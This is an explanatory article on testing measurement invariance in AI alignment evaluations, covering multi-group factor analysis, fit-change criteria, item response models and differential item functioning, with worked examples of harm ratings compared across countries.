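# Measurement invariance: testing whether AI alignment evaluations mean the same across populations

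## What alignment evaluations measure, and when two groups' scores can be compared

A test, questionnaire or rating scale has measurement invariance across a set of groups when people or objects that are alike in the attribute being measured get the same distribution of scores in every group. Psychologists and survey researchers rely on this property when they compare men with women, or one country with another, because a gap between average scores can come from the attribute itself or from the way each group uses the instrument.

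The same ambiguity arises in AI evaluation. An alignment evaluation is any procedure that scores how well an AI system's behaviour fits human values or safety requirements, and evaluators often pool or compare these scores across countries, languages and demographic groups. Suppose raters in one country mark a chatbot's replies as more harmful than raters in another country do. The two groups may hold different values, or they may hold the same values but differ in how readily they choose the top of a five-point scale. Either explanation could produce the same difference in average scores.

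### Four kinds of evaluation

The most direct kind is the human rating, in which people read a reply and mark how harmful, offensive or helpful they find it. In DICES-990, a dataset of chatbot conversations, 119 raters in the United States and India gave about 51,000 safety ratings to 990 items. Datasets like this are rare. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) screened 1,062 candidate records and found only eight datasets that report both the raters' demographics and where they come from.

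Preference choices require less of raters, who see two or more replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to evaluate models and also to train them, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow users' requests. Next, they collect human choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they optimise the language model so that the reward model scores its replies highly. RLHF is now one stage in a longer sequence of training methods, but it is still where human preferences enter most directly, so quirks in how people choose can end up in the model.

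Annotators' choices also depend on which responses they are offered. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, released 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that affirms their faith, others a secular one. If the AI system never generates the religious answer, nobody can choose it, and that preference won't appear in the data.

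Safety benchmarks are fixed collections of prompts with a rule for scoring the responses. A typical benchmark measures how often an AI system refuses dangerous requests. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass-fail rates. A refusal rate is a proxy for harm, so a change in the rate does not necessarily mean a proportional change in harm.

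Value surveys instead give the AI system a questionnaire that people have also answered, and use the human answers as a reference. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten AI systems and compared the answers with those of 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. For each question, they take the distance between the respondent's answer and the system's, divide it by the number of answer options, and subtract the result from one. If a respondent chose 2 on a five-option question and the system chose 4, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. They then average the scores over questions and people. This calculation assumes that answer options are evenly spaced. Comparing scores between countries also assumes that a 4 in Portugal means the same as a 4 in Poland.

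### One reply, two countries

In a made-up case, a user asks a chatbot for a ten-day fasting plan, and the chatbot writes one that ends with a short warning. A hundred people in each of two countries, A and B, rate the reply from 1 to 5 on three questions: how likely it is to injure someone, how irresponsible the advice is, and how strongly they would object to a teenager reading it. The average rating is 3.6 in country A and 2.9 in country B.

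Harmfulness is the *construct* here, the attribute that the score is meant to measure. Each of the three questions is an *item*, an observable indicator of the construct. Because nobody can observe harmfulness directly, researchers use a statistical model to infer it from the pattern of answers. The inferred quantity is the *latent variable*.

Evaluators make many decisions in getting from the construct to the 3.6. Wallach, Desai and colleagues separate these decisions using a framework from political science in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025). Evaluators start with a broad concept whose meaning people may contest across cultures and languages. They narrow it to an explicit definition, build an instrument, and apply it to get measurements. The instrument includes the annotation guidelines and the rule for combining answers. Evaluators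 also have to decide whom to recruit as annotators. Wallach and colleagues add that an instrument with good evidence of validity in one context may lack it in another, so evaluators have to check again each time they use it in a new context.

How to interpret the 0.7-point gap depends on what the evaluators mean by harmfulness, which they often don't state. If they treat it as a property of the reply that is the same for every reader, then the latent value is the same in both countries by construction, and a systematic gap can only come from the raters and how they used the scale. If they mean harm as the people of each country judge it, the reply may have different latent values in A and B, and some or all of the gap may be real. Ratings of a single reply on a single question cannot separate a real gap from a difference in scale use. To separate them, evaluators need several items or several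 replies, and some reason to believe that at least a few of them work the same way in both countries.

### The definition

The standard definition comes from the psychometrician Mellenbergh, and Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, restate it in general form. Write $Y$ for the observed scores, $Z$ for the latent variable and $G$ for the group. Measurement invariance holds when

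$$P(Y \mid Z, G) = P(Y \mid Z)$$

for every value of $Z$ and every group. In words: once you know the latent value, learning the group tells you nothing more about what score to expect.

If 70% of the ratings given in country A to replies at a particular level of harmfulness are 4 or higher, then 70% of the ratings given in country B to replies at that level must also be 4 or higher. The same must hold for every other rating cutoff and every other level of harmfulness. The condition covers the whole distribution of ratings, so a wider spread in one country would violate it even if the averages were equal.

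Invariance allows the group to affect scores only through the latent variable. The two countries' averages can still differ. If Country B's chatbot produces worse replies, its average should be higher. *Scale length does matter* (D'Urso, De Roover and colleagues, 2021) notes that evaluators who ignore this condition can overstate or understate the difference between groups, on both single items and total scores.

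Adolf and colleagues illustrate a violation of measurement invariance with a questionnaire on agreeableness. Two people are equally agreeable, but one is keener to make a good impression. If that person gives nicer answers as a result, the questionnaire is biased with respect to the wish to look good. The "group" in this example is a personal tendency rather than a nationality. The definition doesn't restrict what the scores, the latent variable and the group can be, so it can also be applied to AI. Researchers usually test invariance in steps (same structure, then equal loadings, then equal intercepts), and each step supports a stronger kind of comparison.

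### What plays which part

Since the definition leaves the parts open, evaluators have to fill them in. Alignment evaluations do so in three ways.

| What the evaluation measures | Object | Item | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, by means of questions | A respondent | A survey question | The respondent's country, language or demographic group |
| Outputs, by means of raters | A reply or other output | A rating question or dimension | The population that the raters come from |
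| AI systems, by means of prompts | An AI system | A benchmark prompt | The language version of the benchmark |

Value surveys belong in the top row, and psychologists built their tests for this setting. AI systems complicate it because they answer the same questions but are unusual respondents. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) recounts that Dorner and colleagues gave a human personality questionnaire to three language models in 2023 and found that the models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, by up to 1.5 scale points. Comparisons between humans and AI systems therefore need checking, as do comparisons across countries and languages.

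When people rate outputs, the raters are part of the instrument. *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects* describes facets models, a family of statistical models that treat both raters and items as instruments. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied one to 50,070 social media comments, which 11,143 annotators had labelled on ten items running from mild disrespect to calls for genocide. The model gives each comment a hatefulness score, each item a difficulty and each annotator a *severity*, which is how strictly they tend to judge the same material. The invariance condition for raters is the same equation with the rater in place of the group: replies with equal latent values should have equal chances of each mark, whoever the rater is. Kelcey, McGinn and Hill (2014), in *Approximate measurement invariance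 in cross-classified rater-mediated assessments*, conclude that when this condition fails, each rater's scores are on a separate scale and lose their common meaning.

Preference choices usually fit the same row, with a single item ("which reply is better?") and a choice instead of a mark. Automated judges fit it too. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, point out that language models now fill every role in an evaluation, as examinees, as judges of other models' outputs, and as raters of human-written text. A language model that grades replies is a rater, and evaluators can ask how severe it is, just as they would with a person.

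In the bottom row the AI systems are the test-takers. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reports giving 102 language models the same 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models the same 400 knowledge questions in seven languages. Neither test concerns safety, but a translated safety benchmark has the same structure. After allowing for some languages being harder overall, the study checks whether a particular question still becomes harder or easier in translation. A question that does shows differential item functioning (DIF), a failure of invariance in a single item. Unlike a person, who normally belongs to one country, the same AI system appears in every language group. A system that scores lower in Swahili than in English may really be less able, or less safe, in Swahili, so the translation is not necessarily the cause.

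Evaluators can use the same ratings to measure different things. When Americans and Indians rate chatbot replies, the ratings measure the replies if the evaluators want to know which ones are harmful. If they want to know what Americans and Indians find harmful, the raters are the objects of measurement and the replies are the items. Evaluators can't say what invariance would mean for their data until they specify which of these they are measuring.

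### Agreement is a different question

Most annotation projects report how often raters agree, with statistics such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. It's natural to read a high value as a sign that the scores are comparable and a low one as a sign that they aren't. Neither inference works. Take harm in the sense of what each country's people judge harmful, and set the averages for one reply against the scales behind them:

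| | Equal averages | Different averages |
|---|---|---|
| **Both groups on one scale** | The groups judge the reply alike | The groups disagree, and the gap shows by how much |
| **Each group on its own scale** | A real difference and a scale difference may have cancelled out | The gap mixes judgement with scale use, in unknown shares |

The bottom left cell is the most misleading. Suppose raters in country A add a point to every harm score, so they give a 3 to harm that raters in country B would give a 2. Now take a reply that people in B find one point more harmful than people in A do. Both groups give it a 3, so the evaluators report consensus even though the two populations disagree.

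High agreement can also come from a shared mistake. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), on AI in education, describes annotators who record "student engagement" by counting raised hands. They may agree almost perfectly and all miss the quiet student who is following closely. Similarly, Sachdeva and Boudol found that nine language models rating hate speech agreed well on the item about violence (an alpha of 0.758), yet the thresholds between its answer options were in the wrong order, a sign that the options did not work as increasing steps.

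A scale can be sound even when agreement between raters is low. Kennedy and colleagues point out that a strict and a lenient rater *should* give the same comment different marks. If each is consistent, the model can estimate the difference in severity and adjust for it. Disagreement may also be a finding in its own right. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI replies on mental health, and only about 27% of the variance in their ratings reflected differences between the replies. Qualitative analysis indicated that the experts diverged systematically because they held different positions on what such a system ought to do. The reliability coefficient alone could not have shown whether they disagreed on principle or each interpreted the scale differently.

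Much of the published evidence shows that groups differ, but not which row of this table the differences belong to. For example, Saakyan and colleagues found that a rater's cultural zone helped to predict safety ratings in six of their eight datasets. That is good evidence that groups differ, but it was not a test of invariance.

### Why pluralistic alignment needs comparable scores

Pluralistic alignment is the aim of having AI systems represent or serve several value systems instead of a single average one. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes three versions. "Overton" pluralism means presenting the range of views that people hold on a contested question. "Steerable" pluralism means faithfully following a particular perspective when a user specifies one. "Distributional" pluralism means giving answers in the same proportions as some population.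 Each version also requires specifying whose preferences count, such as those of a whole population, a country, or a subgroup.

An AI system can match a population's overall opinion while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other favour option A. A system that swaps the two percentages still produces 50% overall, the same as the human figure. Claims of pluralism for particular groups therefore require checking each group separately, and comparing the groups' scores makes sense only if the scores are on the same scale.

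The problem matters in practice for preference training. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists three assumptions behind this training: people have a preference between the replies, the task captures that preference, and combining many answers recovers the truth when people disagree. Researchers in pluralistic alignment have mostly challenged the third. Invariance concerns the second, specifically whether the task captures the same thing in everyone. Asking people the same question twice won't reveal a failure of invariance, because someone who always reads "helpful" in an unusual way will answer consistently.

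If two populations want different things from a chatbot, a developer has reason to let it behave differently for each. But if they want the same thing and only use the rating form differently, the developer should fix the form, because adapting the chatbot would build in a difference that neither population asked for.

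## The three-step test: same structure, same loadings, same intercepts

Evaluators need a model of how people fill in a rating form to tell whether two populations disagree about harm or only use the form differently. The usual model is *multi-group confirmatory factor analysis*. A researcher specifies in advance which items reflect which latent variable and fits that model to all the groups together, then constrains more of its parameters to be equal across groups at each step and checks whether it still fits.

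*Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance* (Meredith, 1993) supplied many of the definitions and proofs behind this procedure. In *A Review and Synthesis of the Measurement Invariance Literature* (2000), Vandenberg and Lance called invariance a "logical prerequisite" for comparing groups, noted that organisational researchers rarely tested it, and proposed a sequence of tests. The usual criteria for passing come from simulation studies by Cheung and Rensvold (2002) and Chen (2007).

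### The factor model

For item $j$ in group $g$, the model is

$$x_{jg} = \tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\,\eta + \varepsilon_{jg}$$

Here $x$ is the answer and $\eta$ is the latent variable, such as how harmful a rater perceives a reply to be. The loading $\lambda$ is how many points the answer rises when $\eta$ rises by one. The intercept $\tau$ is the expected answer when $\eta$ is zero. The residual $\varepsilon$ covers everything else that affects the answer, including carelessness and opinions that only this question touches. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use the same equation to ask whether personality tests written for people work on language models. They describe the loading as the "signal" about the latent variable in the answers to an item.

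Take the chatbot and the two countries from the fasting example again. This time each rater scores one reply, drawn from the same pool in both countries, and answers a fourth question as well: how strongly do you feel the chatbot should have refused? Suppose the four questions have loadings of 1, .8, .9 and .7, and that every intercept is 1. For a rater who perceives harm at a latent value of 2, the model predicts answers of 3.0, 2.6, 2.8 and 2.4, which average 2.70. (The model treats ratings as continuous, so it can predict a 2.6 that nobody can tick. Ordered categories and pass-fail answers have their own versions of the test.)

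Nobody observes $\eta$, so the model has to recover the loadings and intercepts from the answers. If $\kappa_g$ is the average latent value in group $g$ and $\phi_g$ its variance, the model predicts

$$\text{average of } x_{jg} = \tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\kappa_g, \qquad \text{covariance of } x_{jg} \text{ and } x_{kg} = \lambda_{jg}\lambda_{kg}\phi_g$$

The loadings affect how strongly the answers move together, whereas the intercepts affect only the averages. Adding .8 to everyone's answer on one question doesn't change any variance or covariance. This is why Meredith insisted that researchers model the averages as well as the covariances. Wu, Li and Zumbo recommended the same in 2007 for comparisons between countries.

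The latent variable also has no natural unit or zero. If you double every latent value and halve every loading, the predictions stay the same. Researchers have to pick a scale before the model has a single solution, which they call *identifying* the model. They commonly do this by choosing a reference item and fixing its loading and intercept in every group. In the example, the injury question is the reference item, with both numbers fixed at 1. A latent value of 2 is then the amount of perceived harm at which people answer the injury question with a 3 on average.

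### What each step holds equal

With four items, each group supplies 14 observed values: four averages, four variances and six covariances. The model's *degrees of freedom* are the number of observed values minus the number of quantities it has to estimate. This is the number of ways the data could fail to fit the model.

| Step | What the researcher holds equal | Degrees of freedom (four items, two groups) | What a pass permits |
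|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which latent variable | 4 | Using the same set of items as indicators in each group |
| Metric | The above, plus loadings | 7 | Comparing how the latent variable relates to other things |
| Scalar | The above, plus intercepts | 10 | Comparing latent averages |
| Strict | The above, plus residual variances | 14 | Comparing raw scores in full, including their spread |

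In the *configural* step, the researcher requires only the same structure and lets each group have its own loadings and intercepts. The researcher judges the model's fit on its own because there is no earlier model to compare it with. Each group's model estimates 12 quantities: three loadings, three intercepts, four residual variances, and the latent average and variance. That leaves two degrees of freedom per group. The example needed a fourth question because three would give only nine observed numbers for nine unknowns, so the model would reproduce almost any data and the step would test nothing.

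A configural pass is not enough to compare any numbers between countries. The model estimates a latent average for each country, but comparing the two averages would depend entirely on the injury question working the same way in both.

The *metric* step makes the other three loadings equal too, which adds three degrees of freedom. If the fit barely changes, a unit of perceived harm moves each answer by the same amount in A and B. Evaluators can then test, for example, whether an extra unit of perceived harm discourages chatbot use as much in one country as in the other. They still can't compare averages, because the two groups may give different answers at the same level of perceived harm.

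The *scalar* step also sets the remaining three intercepts equal across countries. In the model, a gap between the countries' average answers can then come only from a gap between their latent averages. Evaluators usually want an estimate of this latent gap.

Some researchers add a fourth step, *strict* invariance, which also constrains the residual variances to be equal. This matters when evaluators apply a cutoff to raw scores. Suppose they flag a reply as harmful whenever a rater's four answers average more than 3.5. At a latent value of 2, the expected average is 2.70 in both countries. If normally distributed residuals give that average a standard deviation of .4 in country A and .8 in country B, raters flag about 2% of such replies in A and 16% in B, although they perceive the same harm. Meredith made the same point about hiring, where equally qualified applicants can have different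 chances of selection if a test is noisier for one group. Wu, Li and Zumbo treat strict invariance as necessary for comparability. Researchers who compare only latent averages often stop at the scalar step, since the model separates out the residuals.

A pass applies only to the groups tested. Meredith pointed out that invariance between men and women doesn't guarantee invariance once you split them by age. Similarly, a harm scale could be invariant between the United States and India but not between older and younger Indians.

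### When one question works differently

Suppose people in country B expect companies to refuse anything related to medicine. At every level of perceived harm, they answer the refusal question .8 points higher than people in country A do, so the question's intercept is 1.8 in B and 1 in A. In a variant, the intercept is 1 in both countries, but the loading is 1.4 in B and .7 in A. The latent average is 2 in both countries in either case.

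| Expected answers at latent value 2 | Injury | Irresponsible | Teenager | Refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.70 |
| Country B, refusal intercept 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.90 |
| Country B, refusal loading 1.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 3.05 |

With the higher intercept, the averages are 2.70 and 2.90, and a developer could conclude that people in B find the chatbot more harmful. The scalar step is designed to detect the difference in intercepts. A real difference in perceived harm would raise all four answers in proportion to their loadings, but the gaps on the four questions are 0, 0, 0 and .8. No single latent difference can produce that pattern, so the model fits worse when the intercepts must be equal.

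The test can show that the questions imply different sizes for the gap, but it can't determine which of them is right. The data fit exactly as well if people in B perceive 1.14 units more harm (.8 divided by .7), the refusal question works identically in both countries, and the other three questions all have lower intercepts in B, by 1.14, .91 and 1.03. Most people would prefer the first account because it has one odd question instead of three, but that preference is an assumption. The choice of reference item also matters. A researcher who picked the refusal question would report a latent difference of 1.14 where none exists, unless they stopped when the scalar step failed.

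Changing the loading instead creates an error whose size depends on which replies the raters see. The gap between the averages is .35 at a latent value of 2, .175 at 1, and zero at 0. The two countries will therefore seem to agree if those replies are mostly harmless, but B will seem stricter if they are dangerous. No fixed correction to B's scores can remove this error, so researchers check the loadings before the intercepts.

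Real intercepts often differ because an item also measures something besides its intended construct. Meredith analysed twelve cognitive tests that 86 women and 71 men took. A model in which every sex difference came from the common abilities fitted poorly (chi-square = 191, 137 degrees of freedom). One difference it didn't explain was on a test of general information, and Meredith attributed this difference to the men's longer education. He argued that biased items probably always involve some extra latent variable of this kind. In the made-up example, the extra variable would be people's views about what companies owe their customers.

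### Deciding whether the fit got worse

Requiring equal loadings and intercepts across groups nearly always makes the fit a little worse, if only by chance. Researchers traditionally judged the change with a *chi-square* statistic, which grows with the mismatch between the model's predictions and the data. If the new constraints are true, chi-square should rise by roughly the number of degrees of freedom they add. If it rises much more than that, researchers reject the constraints.

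But chi-square also grows in proportion to the sample. Suppose two groups' loadings differ so slightly that, with 600 raters, the metric constraints add 3 points of chi-square on top of the 3 that chance would add. The total of 6 is below 7.8, the 5% cutoff for three constraints, so the scale will usually pass. With 60,000 raters, the same difference adds about 300 points and the scale fails. *Psychometric validation and measurement invariance of the Health-Promoting Lifestyle Profile II* reports a similar case, using a questionnaire for Honduran university students. When the researchers made the loadings equal for men and women, chi-square rose by 930 on 46 degrees of freedom, where anything above about 63 would be significant. The other measures of fit barely changed.

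Those other measures are the comparative fit index (CFI) and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA). Both start from the excess of chi-square over its degrees of freedom:

$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2 - df}{\chi^2_0 - df_0}, \qquad \text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{G}\,\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2 - df}{df \times N}}$$

The subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which the items are uncorrelated, $G$ is the number of groups, and $N$ is the total sample size. Some programs leave out the $\sqrt{G}$. The CFI is the share of the baseline's misfit that the researcher's model removes, so 1 is perfect. Sample size inflates both the numerator and the denominator of that share, so its effect largely cancels out. The RMSEA measures misfit per degree of freedom, so lower is better.

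In *Evaluating Goodness-of-Fit Indexes for Testing Measurement Invariance* (2002), Cheung and Rensvold simulated how 20 fit indexes change when researchers add invariance constraints. They recommended the change in CFI, along with two less common indexes, because it didn't depend on sample size or model complexity. Under their criterion, a step passes if the CFI falls by no more than .01. Chen's criteria add that the RMSEA should rise by no more than .015. Most studies now apply these two limits at both the metric and scalar steps.

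In the formula, a fall of .01 means that the new constraints have added misfit equal to 1% of the baseline's. That percentage doesn't measure the error in a comparison. A fall of .012 could accompany a negligible error in the gap between two countries or a serious one, so evaluators also need to examine the loadings and intercepts.

The limits are conventions, and researchers disagree about them. Meade, Johnson and Braddy, in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, confirmed on simulated data that such indexes depend much less on sample size than chi-square does, but proposed a far stricter limit for the CFI, a fall of .002. Fan and Sivo, in *Using ΔGoodness-of-Fit Indexes in Assessing Mean Structure Invariance*, questioned the use of these indexes for the scalar step, because statisticians designed them to assess how well a model reproduces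 covariances, and intercepts affect only averages. Cheung and Rensvold also simulated only two groups, whereas an international evaluation may have ten or fifty.

### Reading a table of fit changes

Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, tested a 20-item questionnaire with five latent variables, such as how critically students evaluate AI output. These are their results for 181 women and 161 men at an American university:

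| Step | Chi-square (degrees of freedom) | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 691.1 (320) | .905 | .082 |
| Metric | 706.0 (335) | .905 | .080 |
| Scalar | 724.4 (350) | .904 | .079 |

Each step adds 15 degrees of freedom, which is 20 items minus one reference item for each of the five latent variables. Equal loadings raise chi-square by 14.9, almost exactly the increase expected by chance. Equal intercepts raise it by 18.4, well below the 5% cutoff of 25. The CFI falls by .001 across both steps, and the RMSEA improves because the misfit is spread over more degrees of freedom. The questionnaire therefore passes both steps. It also passes when Hossain and Nawmi compare first-generation students with others, and science and engineering students with the rest.

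The first row shows that the five-part structure had only borderline fit by common rules of thumb, which are a CFI of at least .90 and an RMSEA of at most .08. The later rows show that it fits men and women about equally well, but not that it fits either group well.

The table also shows how lenient the .01 limit is. A configural CFI of .905 implies a baseline misfit of about 3,900, and 1% of that is 39. Chi-square could therefore have risen by about 54 at the metric step (39 plus the 15 expected by chance) before the questionnaire failed, more than twice the 25 points that the chi-square test allows. Under the .002 limit, chi-square could have risen by about 23.

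*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. Making the loadings equal lowered the CFI by only .002. Making the intercepts equal lowered it by .015, which is over the limit for CFI, but raised the RMSEA by .011, which is under the limit for RMSEA. Because the two criteria give different results, the cautious reading is that the six questions support metric but not scalar invariance.

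The survey's item averages suggest that the problem may lie in the question about autonomous weapons. Spanish respondents rated the use of AI to analyse satellite images .22 points higher than British respondents did (5.30 against 5.08). The gap was .98 (4.87 against 3.89) for a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. If both gaps came from a single difference in support for military AI, the second question would need a loading more than four times that of the first, which is hard to believe of two questions on the same short scale. British respondents may object more than Spanish respondents to autonomous killing in particular. That would be a real difference in opinion worth reporting, but a single average of the six questions mixes it with general support for military AI.

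How much this matters depends on the claim. Jungherr and colleagues mainly asked which attitudes are associated with support for the military use of AI, and found that people who see AI as beneficial support it much more. Equal loadings are enough to compare such relationships between countries. Ranking the nine countries by average support would need equal intercepts, and the evidence for those is weak.

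### A shift that every step misses

Now suppose people in country B are a little stricter on all four questions. Their intercepts are higher by .20 on injury, .16 on irresponsibility, .18 on the teenager and .14 on refusal. Perceived harm still averages 2 in both countries. The expected answers in B are 3.20, 2.76, 2.98 and 2.54, which average 2.87, compared with 2.70 in A.

Each of these shifts is exactly .2 times the question's loading. For every question, then,

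$$(\tau_j + .2\lambda_j) + \lambda_j\eta = \tau_j + \lambda_j(\eta + .2)$$

The left side describes a group that perceives the same harm but marks it more severely, and the right side describes one that marks the same way but perceives .2 units more harm. Both sides predict the same averages, variances and covariances, so no sample size can distinguish them. In either case, the questionnaire passes every step, and the model estimates that people in B perceive .2 units more harm than people in A.

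The degrees of freedom show why this happens. The countries' averages can differ on four questions, but the scalar step adds only three degrees of freedom because the model uses one difference to estimate the latent gap. The remaining three test whether all four questions imply the same gap, which they do when every question is off by the same latent amount.

Shifts don't have to match the loadings exactly to look like a latent difference. Suppose people in B add .2 to every answer. A latent difference of about .23 then reproduces the gap on each question to within .04 points, and a mismatch that small would be hard to detect. Even if they add a full point to every answer, one latent difference still accounts for the gaps to within .2 points. The test is therefore poor at detecting a population that is stricter on every question, though it is good at detecting a question that behaves differently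 from the others.

Stretching the scale has the same effect. If all of B's loadings are 10% larger, the model estimates a wider spread of perceived harm and a latent average of 2.2 instead of 2. Meredith proved that bias can also pass the scalar step if a group reacts more strongly to whatever is peculiar to each question, because this changes the residual variances but not the loadings or intercepts. Those variances could just as well differ without bias, because the groups naturally differ.

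A scalar pass therefore supports the conclusion that the latent gap between the populations is real, assuming they don't differ in overall severity. To test that assumption, evaluators need evidence from outside the four ratings. They could check, for example, whether people in B are also more likely to report the chatbot or stop using it after seeing the same replies.

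## Testing rating scales, pairwise choices and pass-fail items

The factor model assumes several questions with continuous answers, but most alignment data don't meet that assumption. Ratings come in a few ordered steps, safety benchmarks record a pass or a fail, and preference data record only which of two replies won. Researchers can still test invariance on such data, but they need models that predict the probability of each answer.

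A bigger obstacle is that most datasets have only one overall rating per reply. In one dataset that Saakyan and colleagues analysed, 4,075 raters gave 139,184 ratings on a single "harmful" scale. Researchers estimate loadings from how strongly answers to different questions vary together, so they can't do it with one question. If ratings vary more in one country, its raters may perceive bigger differences in harm, or they may use more of the scale for the same differences.

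Such data do show how much raters differ on average. Saakyan and colleagues gave every rater and every rated item its own baseline. Of the variance that demographics and cultural values left unexplained, about 21% lay between raters, nearly as much as the 22% between items and their topics. But this analysis assumes that all raters respond equally to a given difference in harm, which is one of the things a test of invariance would have to check.

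### Pass-fail items

A straight line is a poor model of a pass rate. If the chance of passing were $.5 + .2\eta$, it would reach 110% at a latent value of 3. *Item response theory* (IRT) replaces the line with an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. In the one-parameter version, or Rasch model, the chance that an AI system passes an item is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma(\theta - b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

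Here $\theta$ is the latent variable, such as how reliably the system refuses dangerous requests. The item's *difficulty* $b$ is the latent value at which a system passes half the time. A system passes 73% of the time if it is one unit above the difficulty, and 88% if it is two units above. The units are *logits*, because $\theta - b$ is the logarithm of the odds of passing.

The two-parameter model adds a *discrimination* $a$, which sets how steep the curve is:

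$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

A system one unit above an item's difficulty passes 88% of the time if the item's discrimination is 2, but only 62% of the time if it is .5. The item with the lower discrimination therefore separates good systems from bad ones less well.

The three-parameter model adds a floor $c$ for systems that pass by luck:

$$P(\text{pass}) = c + (1 - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

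On a multiple-choice question with four options, $c$ would be about .25. A refusal benchmark can have a floor too, since a weak system may produce nothing dangerous if it doesn't understand the request.

These parameters correspond to those of the factor model. Multiplying out $a(\theta - b)$ gives $a\theta - ab$, which has the same form as $\lambda\eta + \tau$. The discrimination $a$ is the loading $\lambda$, and $-ab$ is the intercept $\tau$, so a high intercept means a low difficulty. Metric invariance requires equal discriminations across groups, and scalar invariance requires equal difficulties as well.

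The choice of model also affects whether a plain pass rate is a good summary. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, shows that under the Rasch model the number of passes captures all the information in the answers about a system's latent value. Under the two-parameter model, passes on highly discriminating items should count for more. Evaluators who report only a pass rate implicitly assume that all their items discriminate equally.

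This assumption is easier to check with AI systems than with people. A person who is asked the same question fifty times will remember it, but evaluators can give a language model the same prompt fifty times, each in a fresh conversation, and directly estimate its chance of passing.

### Rating scales

The *graded response model* is the usual choice for ordered ratings. It treats a five-point scale as four pass-fail questions: whether the rating is at least 2, at least 3, at least 4, and exactly 5.

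$$P(Y \geq k) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b_k)\big), \qquad b_2 < b_3 < b_4 < b_5$$

Each threshold $b_k$ is the latent value at which half the ratings are $k$ or higher. The thresholds needn't be evenly spaced, so the model doesn't assume that going from a rating of 1 to 2 takes as much extra harm as going from 4 to 5. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to language models that grade text, and estimates a separate discrimination and set of thresholds for each wording of the grading prompt.

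Suppose raters in country A have thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, with a discrimination of 1. Raters in country B are the same except that they are reluctant to give a 5, so their top threshold is 2.5. For a reply with a harmfulness of 1.5, half the raters in A give a 5, compared with 27% in B, and the average ratings are 4.06 in A and 3.83 in B. For a reply with a harmfulness of −1.5, the averages are 1.94 and 1.91. The countries seem to agree about mild replies and disagree about dangerous ones, even though their raters perceive the same harm in each reply.

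### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

To show differential item functioning (DIF), an item must behave differently in two groups at the same latent value. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, write the gap between two groups' log odds on an item as

$$\Delta(\theta) = \delta + \gamma\theta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference in intercepts and $\gamma$ the difference in discriminations.

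If $\gamma$ is zero, the gap in log-odds is the same at every latent value, and the DIF is *uniform*. The gap in pass rates still varies. If an item is one logit harder for group B, systems that would pass it 50% of the time in group A pass it 27% of the time in B, and systems that would pass it 95% of the time in A pass it 87% of the time in B.

If $\gamma$ is not zero, the DIF is *non-uniform*. For example, an item might have a difficulty of 0 in both groups and a discrimination of 1 in A and .5 in B. At a latent value of 2, the pass rates are 88% in A and 73% in B. At −2 they are 12% and 27%, so the advantage has moved from A to B. An evaluator who averaged over all the systems could find no gap between the groups.

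### The Mantel-Haenszel test

Researchers can look for DIF without fitting an IRT model by sorting test-takers into bands by total score and comparing the groups' answers within each band. Mantel and Haenszel published the calculation in 1959 for studies of disease. Holland and Thayer discussed it as a way to study test questions at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (1986).

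Suppose a safety benchmark covers AI systems from two groups of developers, and 40 systems from each group fall in the same score band. They do as follows on one prompt:

| | Pass | Fail | Odds of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Group B | 20 | 20 | 1 |

The odds ratio is 3. With several bands, the test combines them into one estimate,

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\sum_s p_{As} f_{Bs} / T_s}{\sum_s f_{As} p_{Bs} / T_s}$$

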